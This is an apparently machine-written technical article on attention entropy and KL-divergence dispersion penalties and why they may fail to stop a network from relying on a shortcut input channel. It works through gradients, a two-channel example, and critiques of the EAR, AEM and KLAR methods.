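# Attention dispersion penalties and reliance on a single input feature

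## Attention over input features and reliance on one of them

Attention is a neural network component that takes a weighted average of several parts of an input. The network computes new weights for each example, so a classifier of film reviews can give most of the weight to one word in one review and to a different word in the next. Attention layers are central to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and engineers also use them to combine readings from several sensors.

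A network with an attention layer can come to depend on a single part of its input. This does harm if the part stops being informative, either because a sensor fails or because the part predicted the label in the training data for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. To prevent this dependence, developers can add a dispersion penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. The penalty grows as the attention weights concentrate on a few parts, so it is meant to keep the weights spread out. Whether it prevents the dependence depends on how a part's attention weight relates to that part's effect on the network's output.

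### The attention layer, step by step

An input channel is a separately identifiable part of the input, such as a sensor, a modality (audio or video, for example), a column of a table, a token (a word or word fragment) or an image patch. Earlier layers turn each channel i into a list of numbers, its feature vector xᵢ. The attention layer takes these vectors as input and passes its output to the classifier.

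1. A learned matrix turns xᵢ into a key kᵢ. The dot product of the key with a query vector q gives the channel's score, zᵢ = q·kᵢ.
2. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The weights are never negative and sum to one.
3. Another learned matrix turns xᵢ into a value vector vᵢ, the content that the attention weight multiplies.
4. The layer adds up the weighted values, h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ.
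5. The classifier computes an output from the sum, f = u·h + b, where u and b are learned. In a two-class problem the sign of f gives the class.

Because the softmax is exponential, modest differences between scores become large differences between weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the top score rises to 4, its channel's weight rises to about 0.94. Concentration means that most of the attention weight falls on one or a few channels.

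Combining the last two steps gives f = b + Σᵢ aᵢ(u·vᵢ). Each channel therefore contributes its attention weight aᵢ times u·vᵢ, where u·vᵢ depends on the value vector and the classifier.

Designs differ mainly in where the query comes from. In *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (2026), the layer computes the query from an equally weighted average of the modalities, then scores each modality against that query. *Incomplete Multimodal Learning for Remote Sensing Data Fusion* (2023) scores optical, radar, elevation and map inputs with a small network and a learned vector. In *SPECTRA* (2026), a network that recognises activities from wearable sensors, each channel has its own query, so the weights form a square table instead of a single row. The network also adds the attention output to the original features, so a channel with a tiny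 attention weight still reaches the classifier.

### Sensors, tokens and patches

The arithmetic is the same for all kinds of channel, but "one channel" means something different in each. Sensor channels are few and fixed. The wearable devices in *SPECTRA* typically supply three to six, and channel 2 is the same axis of the same instrument in every example. Even with sensors, a modality may have no single weight, because the softmax can be computed separately at each location. *SFusion* (2022), a method for merging image modalities, does this at every voxel (a point in a three-dimensional image).

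A text can have hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the word at a given position differs from text to text. Transformers also stack many attention layers. After the first layer, the vector at each position contains information from other positions, so a weight in a later layer is no longer a weight on one input word. The same mixing occurs in vision transformers, which divide an image into a grid of patches, commonly 196. If a background that reveals the label covers half of those patches, the attention weights can be widely spread and still fall on that shortcut.

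Most of the experimental evidence on dispersion comes from tokens and patches, but the worry about a single failing input applies most to sensors. Results from one setting may therefore not carry over to the other.

### Measuring reliance

An attention weight is a quantity inside the model, whereas experimenters measure reliance by intervening. They change one channel, leave the others alone, and record how much the output or the error changes. They can remove the channel by replacing it with zeros, an average or a black area; shuffle it, so that each example receives the value of another example at random; or swap its value for one from an example of a different class.

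In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) used shuffling to define "model reliance" as the expected loss when one variable's value comes from an independent example, divided by the ordinary expected loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means the loss doubles. They also stressed that models with nearly equal accuracy can rely on different variables. A dispersion penalty depends on this, because if every accurate model had to rely on the same channel, the penalty could only make the model worse.

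All these tests are hard to interpret when channels are correlated, as two channels that predict the same label usually are. Shuffling one channel creates combinations that never occur. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling pregnancy status makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. They also simulated ten inputs with known coefficients and gave two of them a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, the shuffling test ranked the correlated pair above three inputs with the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient. For linear models, the order was correct. They traced the inflated rankings to extrapolation, since the random forests and neural networks had no training data near the shuffled points.

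One remedy is to shuffle an input only among values that are plausible given the other inputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, did this for a linear model with interaction terms that predicts Boston house prices. The importance of one zoning variable was about 220 under free shuffling, although the variance of the prices themselves is only about 84. Under the restricted shuffle it was 0.72. But the restricted shuffle also measures something different, because it counts only what the other inputs cannot supply. In the ten-input simulation, the true importance of a correlated input therefore falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332 when the correlation rises from zero to 0.9, even though its coefficient is unchanged.

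Removing a channel and training a new model has a similar effect. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) notes that the resulting importance is near zero for a highly correlated input, because the new model relies on the correlated partner instead. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) worked out the linear case in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*. On a square-root scale, shuffle importance equals the coefficient times √2 and the input's standard deviation. Remove-and-refit importance is roughly the coefficient times (1 − Δ), where Δ runs from 0 for independent inputs towards 1 for inputs that duplicate each other. They describe shuffle importance as measuring sensitivity and remove-and-refit importance as measuring necessity. Predicting what an existing model will do when a channel goes wrong requires a measure of sensitivity, which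 retraining does not provide.

Testing channels in pairs helps to some extent. *iLOCO* (2025) points out that removing both members of a correlated pair reveals importance that is hidden when only one is removed. Nothing helps when the correlation is perfect, and *Feature Importance* (2023) concludes that the importance of such an input is not identifiable from data.

Removing features without retraining has its own problem, because a blank is an unusual input. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the bias that blacked-out pixels introduce and found that it has less effect on transformers, which can process an image with patches left out. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives a medical example in which masking irrelevant regions pushed predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour remained visible.

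Swapping and removal can support opposite conclusions. When researchers combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, convolutional image classifiers often follow the texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead suppressed one property at a time and reported that these networks depend more on local shape. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) objected that blurring a picture and distorting it destroy different amounts of information about its category. When they compared the two at similar damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suppresses texture, than from distortion. Their damage scale relies on handcrafted image features and two particular operations, so the question remains open. Shape and texture are properties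 of a whole picture rather than input channels, but the distinction between the tests also applies to channels. A swap shows which cue a model follows when cues disagree, while removal shows how much its ordinary accuracy depends on each one. The swap is closer to the failure that occurs when a shortcut's relationship to the label reverses in use.

### Shortcuts, and why networks learn them first

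A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. A core feature predicts the label in both settings. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, the bird is the core feature and the background is the shortcut. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, while the test images have a balanced mix.

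*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which two examples have the same value of a core feature if and only if they have the same label. Few real sensors would meet this definition. The looser definition allows a core feature to be noisy, provided that its noise stays the same.

One explanation of why networks learn shortcuts first uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures, for each pair of examples, how much a training step on one changes the output on the other. The kernel's eigenvectors are patterns of output across the examples. For a very wide network with squared-error loss, the remaining error along a pattern with eigenvalue κ shrinks as exp(−ηκt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster. Lim, Kim and Moon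 (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, applied this to a linear network trained on clustered data, where most examples were in clusters that share the shortcut. Directions towards the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut faster.

The advantage remains after training converges. For clusters with means at right angles, the final coefficient on a cluster's direction has size πm/(V + πm²), where π is the cluster's share of the data, m the length of its mean and V the average variance within clusters. The coefficient grows with π unless V is zero, in which case it is 1/m for clusters of any size. Lim and colleagues also showed that penalizing the size of the network's outputs, an existing method for reducing reliance on shortcuts, can leave the imbalance in place. Their measurements on ResNet-18, a standard image network, agreed with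 the theory on Waterbirds and a set of celebrity portraits. The proofs cover only linear networks, and the result on speed also assumes infinite width.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer nonlinear network. The label depends on whether two inputs differ, which is the core feature and a rule that no linear function can express. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in all but a small minority of examples. The network's shortcut component grows exponentially fast and suppresses the core feature. As the dimension of the data increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, even though the core feature perfectly predicts the label. The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero. With a constant share, simulations suggest that the network eventually also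 learns the rule while retaining the shortcut.

Li and colleagues saw the same order in coloured images of digits, where the network learned colour before digit shape. In their theory, training on small random batches favours the core feature, while training on the full data set favours the shortcut. This seems to conflict with the result of LaBonte and Muthukumar, who also train on random batches. The two results may be compatible, since LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires very large batches, whereas Li and colleagues assume that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist.

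### The hope behind dispersion

Suppose the second factor in a channel's contribution, u·vᵢ, has absolute value at most B. If the attention weights stay fixed, changing channel i can then move the output by at most 2aᵢB. With ten channels of equal weight, this limit is B/5. The hope behind dispersion is that no single channel can decide the output if none has a large weight.

Designers of sensor systems had practical reasons to avoid relying on one input. *Latent Variable Algorithms for Multimodal Learning and Sensor Fusion* (2019) used a layer that weighted audio, still images and optical flow in a speech task. When the video became corrupted, the layer shifted weight to the audio, as it should. Yet throughout the sample one of the three inputs dominated, and the paper proposed changing the softmax to encourage less sparse weights. *SFusion* also presents its weighting as a way to avoid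 reliance on a particular modality.

*GenHAR* (2026), a system that recognises the activities of delivery workers, compares attention across sensor channels with attention across frequencies. The weights were spread widely across channels, whereas nearly all the weights across frequencies fell near one frequency. The version with attention across channels performed better. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two versions also attend to different things, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of spreading.

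*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained to recognise a formal language learned its output layer before its attention weights. If the same happens in shortcut problems, a classifier could come to depend on the shortcut while its attention weights are still nearly equal, and a dispersion penalty would then have almost nothing to penalise.

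### A two-channel example

In a simple example, a label and two input channels each take the values plus or minus one, and the two label values are equally common. The shortcut channel matches the label in 95% of training examples and the core channel in 85%, and their errors are independent given the label. The shortcut's correlation with the label is then 0.9, the core channel's is 0.7, and their correlation with each other is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

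A least-squares fit without any penalty chooses a coefficient p for the shortcut and r for the core channel that satisfy

p + 0.63r = 0.9
0.63p + r = 0.7

The solution is p ≈ 0.76 and r ≈ 0.22. The output has magnitude 0.98 when the channels agree. When they disagree, it has magnitude 0.54 and the sign of the shortcut, so the decision always follows the shortcut. Accuracy is 95% in training, but it drops to 5% in deployment if the shortcut's agreement with the label falls to 5%. A model that used only the core channel would score 85% in both settings.

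The fit is correct for its training data. The channels disagree in 18.5% of training examples, and the shortcut is right in 77% of those. No rule that uses these two channels is more than 95% accurate, and nothing in the data indicates that the shortcut is the channel that will fail. During gradient descent from zero, the stronger channel also crowds out the weaker one. The shortcut and core coefficients start to grow in the ratio 0.9 to 0.7, but the core coefficient peaks at about 0.33 and then falls to 0.22 as the shortcut coefficient keeps rising.

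The intervention tests give the following results for this one model. The last row requires a new fit.

| Intervention | Shortcut channel: accuracy | Shortcut channel: squared error | Core channel: accuracy | Core channel: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.16 |
| Replace with zero | 85% | 0.74 | 95% | 0.21 |
| Shuffle | 50% | 1.32 | 95% | 0.26 |
| Swap for the opposite class | 5% | 2.48 | 95% | 0.36 |
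| Remove and refit | 85% | 0.51 | 95% | 0.19 |

Because the model relies on the shortcut, intervening on it lowers accuracy by 10, 45 or 90 points, depending on the intervention. The model's reliance on the core channel is zero when measured by accuracy and small when measured by squared error. Fisher and colleagues' ratio is 8.2 for the shortcut and 1.6 for the core channel.

An attention layer can produce the same outputs with attention weights of 0.78 and 0.22 if each value is the channel's reading times 0.98. If the attention weights were equal and the values stayed the same, the two contributions would cancel whenever the channels disagreed, and neither channel could decide the output alone. However, a larger value vector for the shortcut would restore the old decision.

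## How dispersion penalties are written and trained

A dispersion penalty adds one term to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + λP(a)

Here a = (a₁, …, aₙ) are the attention weights for one example, P is the penalty, and λ is its strength, which the developer chooses. The penalty has no effect at λ = 0, but at very large λ every weight approaches 1/n and the layer becomes a plain average of the value vectors. Developers can choose among several formulas for P, which differ mainly in how they affect a layer that already gives nearly all its weight to one channel.

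### The main formulas

Most of the penalties below use attention entropy, H(a) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ, which is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Entropy is 0 when one channel has all the weight and log n when all n channels have equal weight, so P = −H penalises concentration. exp(H) is an effective number of channels, because it equals m when m channels share the weight equally.

*Processing Megapixel Images with Deep Attention-Sampling Models* (Katharopoulos and Fleuret, 2019) used this form in a network that computes attention weights from a low-resolution copy of an image and then processes only a sample of full-resolution patches. The penalty was meant to keep the network exploring different patches early in training. *AEM* (Zhang, Shui and colleagues, 2024) proposed Attention Entropy Maximization for microscope slides with one label per slide. Its loss has the same form, cross-entropy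 plus λ Σᵢ aᵢ log aᵢ, and the channels are again image patches.

Another way to measure concentration is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two distributions and depends on their order. Let U be the uniform distribution, with 1/n on each channel. The divergence of the weights from uniform is

KL(a‖U) = Σᵢ aᵢ log(naᵢ) = log n − H(a)

The term log n does not depend on the network's parameters. KL(a‖U) therefore has exactly the same gradient as negative entropy, even if n varies between examples. Reversing the order gives a different penalty:

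KL(U‖a) = −log n − (1/n) Σᵢ log aᵢ

KL(a‖U) never exceeds log n, but KL(U‖a) grows without limit as any single weight approaches zero. If two of four channels share all the weight equally, KL(a‖U) is log 2, or 0.69, while KL(U‖a) is infinite. KL(U‖a) therefore penalises the neglect of any channel, even when the others share the weight evenly.

The sum of squared weights, Σᵢ aᵢ², ranges from 1/n when the weights are equal to 1 when one channel has all the weight. It equals 1/n plus the squared distance between the weights and the uniform distribution. Its reciprocal is a second effective number of channels, more sensitive to a dominant weight than exp(H). If one of 10,000 patches has half the weight and the rest share the other half equally, the entropy is about 5.3 nats, the same as for an even spread over 200 patches, but the reciprocal of the sum of squares is about 4.

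A cap penalizes only the largest weight, and only when it exceeds a chosen level c: P = max(0, a_max − c). The level c must be at least 1/n, since otherwise no set of weights could satisfy the cap. A cap directly limits 2aᵢB, the bound on one channel's effect at fixed attention weights, while an entropy penalty limits this bound only loosely, as the 10,000-patch example shows.

An entropy target sets a desired amount of spread, H\*, with a tolerance δ. The penalty max(0, |H − H\*| − δ) is zero when the attention entropy H is within δ of H\*, and grows as H moves further away in either direction. A one-sided version, max(0, H\* − δ − H), penalises only attention that is too concentrated. A developer who wants a spread equivalent to three equally weighted channels out of four would set H\* = log 3.

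The two-sided version is useful where attention can also be too spread out. Araabi, Niculae and Monz, in *Entropy– and Distance-Regularized Attention Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, found that translation systems trained on little data had dispersed attention, while those trained on plenty of data often had peaked attention. Mali and Shelhamer (2026), in *LookSharp*, minimise attention entropy in the last layer of a vision transformer while the model is in use, and report better robustness on shifted data. Neither paper studies reliance on one channel, but both are evidence against the assumption that more dispersion is always safer.

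*Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) uses a more general form, which penalises the distance between the attention weights a and a reference distribution r chosen by the developer. The paper compares squared error, KL(r‖a) and KL(a‖r) as measures of this distance. With a uniform reference, these become the penalties above. The paper's own reference is a bell curve over the slices of a CT scan, with the same mean and variance as the current attention weights. The training code treats the curve as a constant when calculating gradients, so the penalty moves the weights towards the curve and not the reverse. But the curve narrows whenever the weights narrow, so this penalty gives attention a smooth shape without preventing concentration.

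### Gradients with respect to the scores

Training changes the attention weights through the scores z, so the gradient with respect to the scores determines what a penalty can do. The derivative of the softmax is ∂aᵢ/∂zₖ = aᵢ(1[i=k] − aₖ), where 1[i=k] equals 1 if i = k and 0 otherwise. For negative entropy, the chain rule gives

∂(−H)/∂zₖ = Σᵢ (log aᵢ + 1) aᵢ (1[i=k] − aₖ) = aₖ(log aₖ + H)

An equivalent expression is aₖ(zₖ − z̄), where z̄ = Σᵢ aᵢzᵢ is the attention-weighted average score. Gradient descent lowers scores above this average and raises scores below it, scaling each change by the channel's own weight. If a channel has almost no weight, its score therefore barely rises.

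For KL(U‖a), the same calculation gives

∂KL(U‖a)/∂zₖ = aₖ − 1/n

This gradient lacks the factor aₖ, so a channel with a weight near zero still receives a push of about 1/n.

With weights of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the entropy is 0.168 nats out of a maximum of 1.386. The entropy gradient is 0.97 × (−0.030 + 0.168) = 0.133 on the top score and 0.01 × (−4.605 + 0.168) = −0.044 on each other score. For KL(U‖a), the gradient is 0.97 − 0.25 = 0.72 on the top score and 0.01 − 0.25 = −0.24 on each other score. The table compares all the forms at these weights, using a cap of 0.5 and a one-sided entropy target of log 3 with a tolerance of 0.1.

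| Penalty | Gradient for score k | Value | Gradient, top score | Gradient, each other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy, −H | aₖ(log aₖ + H) | −0.168 | 0.133 | −0.044 |
| KL(a‖U) | aₖ(log aₖ + H) | 1.219 | 0.133 | −0.044 |
| KL(U‖a) | aₖ − 1/n | 2.075 | 0.720 | −0.240 |
| Sum of squares | 2aₖ(aₖ − Σᵢ aᵢ²) | 0.941 | 0.056 | −0.019 |
| Cap, when exceeded | a_max(1[k=max] − aₖ) | 0.470 | 0.029 | −0.010 |
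| Entropy target, when missed | aₖ(log aₖ + H) | 0.831 | 0.133 | −0.044 |

The gap widens as attention becomes more extreme. When one channel has a weight of 0.9997 and the other three have 0.0001 each, the entropy gradient on the top score drops to 0.0028, while that of KL(U‖a) rises to 0.7497. As attention approaches one-hot, with all the weight on one channel, the gradient of KL(U‖a) approaches 0.75, while the gradients of entropy and every other penalty in the table approach zero. An entropy target changes where the penalty stops acting but does not help a layer that has already saturated.

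The entropy gradient is largest when attention is moderately concentrated. If one channel has weight p and the others share the rest equally, the gradient on the top score is p(1 − p)d, where d is the gap between the top score and the others. With four channels, this gradient peaks at about 0.41 when p ≈ 0.74. An entropy penalty therefore works best if it starts before attention saturates.

KL(U‖a) takes more care to implement. Padding tokens have an attention weight of exactly zero, which would make the penalty infinite, so the code must exclude them from both the sum and n. Computing log aᵢ directly from the scores also avoids taking the logarithm of a weight that has rounded to zero.

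All these penalties depend only on the attention weights, so they produce no gradient for the classifier or for the matrix that produces the value vectors. They do produce gradients for the earlier layers, which supply both keys and values. But none of them directly discourages a larger value vector for the shortcut, which is the change that restored the old decision in the two-channel example.

### Which divergence did the AEM study test?

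Zhang and colleagues compared negative entropy with a KL divergence from uniform on three sets of slides. Negative entropy improved on the unpenalised model in all three. The divergence beat the unpenalised model in one set but did worse than it in the other two, both from the CAMELYON collections of cancer slides. They argue that the two penalties differ because only the divergence uses a reference distribution, which is uniform.

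That argument fails for KL(a‖U). Its gradient is identical to the entropy gradient, so two training runs with the same λ and random seed would match apart from rounding error. The paper gives neither a formula nor a direction for the divergence in this comparison. The experiment may have used KL(U‖a), which could explain the result. The built-in divergence function in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, computes that direction when given log attention weights as the input and the uniform distribution as the target. A different scaling or a poorly matched λ could also have produced the result, so the direction remains a guess.

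KL(U‖a) will probably do harm on slides with small tumours, because it pushes hard to raise the weight of healthy tissue. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patches contain tumour and share nearly all the weight, while each of the other 9,900 has a weight of 10⁻⁸. Summed over the scores of those 9,900 patches, the gradient is about −0.0014 for the entropy penalty and −0.99 for KL(U‖a). Attention that finds the whole tumour is therefore acceptable under an entropy penalty of moderate strength but heavily penalized by KL(U‖a).

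### Setting the penalty strength

The task loss also acts on the scores through the softmax, so its gradient vanishes under one-hot attention too. Consider again one channel with weight p and n − 1 others with equal weights and equal contributions. Let s be the amount by which the task loss falls per unit of weight moved to the top channel. The task gradient on the top score is then −p(1 − p)s, and an entropy penalty contributes λp(1 − p)d. They balance when

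d = s/λ

The top channel's weight is then exp(s/λ) times that of each other channel. In this simple case λ acts as a softmax temperature, so doubling it halves the score gap. At high concentration both gradients become small together, and the layer changes slowly in either direction. The task loss does not outweigh the entropy penalty there because the factor p(1 − p) has cancelled.

For KL(U‖a), the balance is p(1 − p)s = λ(p − 1/n). With four channels, s = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the top channel has a weight of 0.98 under the entropy penalty and 0.86 under KL(U‖a). At λ = 0.5 the weights are close, at 0.48 and 0.50. The direction of the KL divergence matters most when λ is small compared with how strongly the task favors concentration. λ has to be tuned separately for each penalty.

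In real training with cross-entropy loss, s shrinks as the network classifies an example more confidently, so a constant λ becomes relatively stronger late in training. AEM's developers choose a constant λ using validation data, and Harvey and colleagues fix λ at 1 in their main experiments. Developers can instead raise λ gradually, which lets the network find useful channels first, or start with a high λ and reduce it, which suits the early exploration that Katharopoulos and Fleuret had in mind. If λ returns to zero, however, only the task loss acts on the attention weights, and they may concentrate again. Developers can also use a feedback rule that, after each step, raises λ if entropy is below the target and lowers it if entropy is above.

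When the penalty starts matters especially for shortcuts, because the gradient of an entropy penalty is close to zero once attention has saturated on the shortcut. KL(U‖a) avoids this problem, but no function of the attention weights can reduce a dependence that exists even when the weights are equal.

Validation data from the same source as the training data are also a poor basis for choosing λ. The shortcut predicts the label in both sets, so a search for the highest validation accuracy can select a λ that leaves the shortcut in place, as it would in the two-channel example. A developer needs either some data in which the shortcut fails or a limit on concentration based on another criterion, such as the largest acceptable error from one broken sensor.

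The length of the input also affects λ. The entropy of attention over n inputs is at most log n, which is 1.4 nats for four sensors and 9.2 nats for 10,000 patches. Dividing the entropy by log n puts examples of different lengths on the same scale from 0 to 1, but it also divides the gradient by log n.

### Layers, heads and batches

When a network has one attention layer over sensors, it is obvious where to apply the penalty. A transformer has many layers, each with several heads (attention calculations that run in parallel with their own scores and values), and in self-attention every token has its own set of weights over the tokens. Developers therefore have to decide which layers, heads and tokens' weights to include in the penalty.

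Dispersion penalties differ in which attention weights they cover. Entropy-based Attention Regularization (EAR), a penalty for text classifiers, covers every layer. Harvey and colleagues penalize only the last self-attention layer, with a separate reference curve for each head. In one two-stage version of AEM, the network divides a slide into four groups of patches, and the penalty covers only the attention within groups, where there are more items to spread over than the four groups themselves. In a transformer's later layers, each position already combines information from several words, so equal attention weights there do not imply equal use of the input words. Penalizing every layer avoids guessing where concentration matters, but it restricts heads that need to select particular tokens.

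The effect of the penalty also depends on which tokens' attention it covers. A typical text classifier makes its final prediction from the vector at one special position, which collects information about the whole text. If the penalty averages over the attention weights of every token in a 32-token text, that position supplies only 1/32 of the term in each layer. Mali and Shelhamer target the attention from this special position to the image patches, but with the opposite sign.

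In a language model that generates text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Its attention entropy is therefore always zero for the first token, at most log 2 for the second, and at most log 10 for the tenth. An average of raw entropies depends less on early positions than on later ones, unless the code divides each entropy by its maximum.

Averaging the heads' weights before taking the entropy is not the same as averaging their entropies afterwards. For M heads with weights a⁽¹⁾, …, a⁽ᴹ⁾ and average ā,

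H(ā) = (1/M) Σₘ H(a⁽ᵐ⁾) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(a⁽ᵐ⁾‖ā)

The last term measures how much the heads differ and is never negative. If twelve heads each put all their weight on a different token, their average entropy is zero, but the entropy of their average is log 12, or 2.48 nats. Averaging the heads before taking the entropy therefore lets each head concentrate its weight, provided the heads focus on different tokens, whereas averaging the heads' entropies requires each head to spread out. EAR averages the heads first, while AEM, for ordinary multi-head attention, takes the entropy of each of eight heads and then averages.

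The same identity applies to a batch of examples if M counts examples instead of heads. A penalty on H(ā) for the whole batch discourages a layer from putting all its weight on sensor 2 every time, but the layer can still put all its weight on one sensor in each example. With two sensors, that could be sensor 1 in half of the examples and sensor 2 in the other half. Batch entropy would be at its maximum, yet a failure of sensor 1 could ruin half of the predictions. A penalty within each example addresses that risk, but it also brings uninformative sensors into every prediction. Batch averaging makes sense only for channels with a fixed identity, such as sensors, and not for tokens.

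Entropy penalties are harder to apply to long inputs because fast "fused" implementations of attention compute the output in blocks and never store the full table of weights, which the usual penalty code needs. Entropy also equals log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − z̄, and *online attention entropy* (2025), a blog post with code, uses this formula to accumulate the entropy block by block. Its code covers only the forward calculation, which is enough for monitoring. Training with the penalty would also require a backward calculation, which can use the formula aₖ(zₖ − z̄).

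### Penalties that make heads differ

Some methods use several heads and penalise their overlap. ACMIL, an earlier method for microscope slides from some of the AEM researchers, has five attention branches. Its diversity penalty is the average cosine similarity between the attention vectors of each pair of branches:

P = [2/(M(M − 1))] Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(a⁽ⁱ⁾, a⁽ʲ⁾)

A penalty on the cosine similarity between two branches' attention weights penalizes overlap between the branches rather than concentration within each one, so it is not a dispersion penalty. If both branches weight every patch equally, their attention is as dispersed as possible, but their cosine is 1, the worst value. The cosine falls to 0, the best value, when each branch puts all its weight on a different patch.

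A model can also satisfy a diversity penalty without reducing its reliance on a shortcut. One head can give all its weight to the shortcut while the others concentrate on uninformative channels, such as punctuation in text or blank areas in an image. The attention vectors do not overlap, so the penalty is zero. If the uninformative channels have value vectors near zero, the shortcut alone still determines the prediction.

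ACMIL partly closes this loophole by training each branch to predict the label on its own, so a branch that selects only blank tissue increases the loss. This works less well when a shortcut covers many patches, because the branches can use different parts of the same background. Zhang and colleagues also combined ACMIL with a separate entropy penalty on each branch, but high entropy within each branch conflicts with low overlap between branches. If the five branches divide the patches equally and each spreads its weight evenly over its share, their overlap is zero, but each has an entropy of log(n/5), which is 1.61 nats below the maximum.

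### The second softmax in EAR

Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, developed EAR to make hate-speech classifiers less dependent on identity terms such as "women", without requiring a list of those terms. They applied it to BERT, a widely used transformer for text. The calculation has an unusual step:

1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads.
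2. Apply a softmax to these averages.
3. Compute the entropy of the result for each token.
4. Average over tokens, sum over layers and average over the batch. Then multiply by the penalty strength and subtract the product from the task loss.

The softmax in step 2 flattens the averaged attention distribution. Its inputs all lie between 0 and 1, so no output can be more than e ≈ 2.718 times as large as another. *Weigh Your Own Words* (Bonaldi, Attanasio et al., 2023), a later paper by a team that includes two of EAR's developers, describes the softmax as restoring a probability distribution, but an average of distributions already sums to one.

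Take a text of 32 tokens in which every head gives all its weight to the same token. After the second softmax, that token has a weight of e/(e + 31) ≈ 0.081 and each other token has about 0.030. The entropy is

log(e + 31) − e/(e + 31) ≈ 3.518 − 0.081 = 3.437 nats

For a text of 32 tokens, the maximum entropy is log 32 ≈ 3.466 nats. With the second softmax, even the most concentrated attention possible scores within 1% of that maximum; without it, the entropy would be zero. The second softmax therefore shrinks the penalty's range from 3.466 nats to 0.028, a factor of more than 120. For longer texts of n tokens, the range is roughly 1/n, so at 512 tokens it is only 0.0019 nats.

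The code matches this description. FairLangProc, a Python library of fairness methods for language models, contains a version of the EAR function and credits the EAR repository as its source. The function averages the heads, removes padding and applies a softmax before it computes the entropy. In the example that Attanasio and colleagues published with their code, the inputs are BERT's attention values, which have already passed through the model's own softmax.

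The same example sets the penalty strength to 0.01. For a 32-token text in a 12-layer BERT, switching every attention distribution from one-hot to uniform then changes the loss by 12 × 0.028 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003. With ordinary entropy, the change would be 0.42. For comparison, a two-class classifier that gives each class a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of 0.69.

The second softmax also shrinks the gradient. With one head, 32 tokens, a top weight of 0.97 and the rest shared equally, the gradient on the top score is 0.201 for ordinary negative entropy and 0.0021 with the second softmax. A small term can still alter attention over thousands of steps where the task gradient is also small, so EAR may still have an effect. But its reported gains on text classifiers are weak evidence for strong dispersion, and a strength of 0.01 in EAR is not comparable with λ = 0.01 in AEM. The treatment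 of layers adds another factor of 12 for a 12-layer model, because the code sums over layers whereas Bonaldi and colleagues write EAR as an average.

The second softmax causes a further problem in Kullback-Leibler Attention Regularization (KLAR), which Bonaldi and colleagues introduced for writing replies to hate speech. KLAR penalises KL(a‖t), where the target t gives a chosen share of attention to a list of relevant words and spreads the rest evenly. In their illustration, one relevant word has a target share of 0.6. But after the second softmax, a single word among n tokens can have a share of at most e/(e + n − 1), which is 0.58 when n = 3 and falls as n grows. With three or more tokens, the target is therefore out of reach, and the penalty is lowest when the relevant word has all of the original attention weight instead of 60% of it.

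## What can be proved about dispersion and reliance

Equal attention weights do not limit reliance on a channel, because the value vectors can make up for any change in the weights. In the two-channel example, the least-squares fit has coefficients of 0.76 for the shortcut and 0.22 for the core channel. If both attention weights are one half, values of about 1.52 and 0.44 times the readings give the same coefficients. Attention entropy is then at its maximum, log 2, and a penalty on unequal weights is at its minimum. Yet the model computes the same function of its inputs, so every intervention on them has the same effect, and swapping the shortcut still cuts accuracy from 95% to 5%.

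The rescaling works for any number of channels. If the weights a₁, …, aₙ are the same for every example, a network can replace each with 1/n and multiply value vector i by naᵢ. If the weights vary between examples, the network must be more flexible. With a fixed query, aᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the exponentials and exp(zᵢ) depends only on channel i. Layers that process each channel separately could then multiply its value vector by exp(zᵢ), and equal attention would give the old sum h multiplied by Z/n. Because Z/n is positive, every decision in a two-class problem with b = 0 would stay the same.

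Weight decay, a standard penalty on squared parameters, only weakly discourages this. The squared multipliers of the two readings sum to 1.93 with attention weights of 0.78 and 0.22, and to 2.51 with equal weights.

### Other routes around the weights

Earlier layers can also preserve a model's reliance on a shortcut, even without large values, by copying the shortcut into other positions before attention averages them. For example, if a mixing layer writes 0.76 × shortcut + 0.22 × core into both positions, equal attention over the two equally large vectors returns the original solution.

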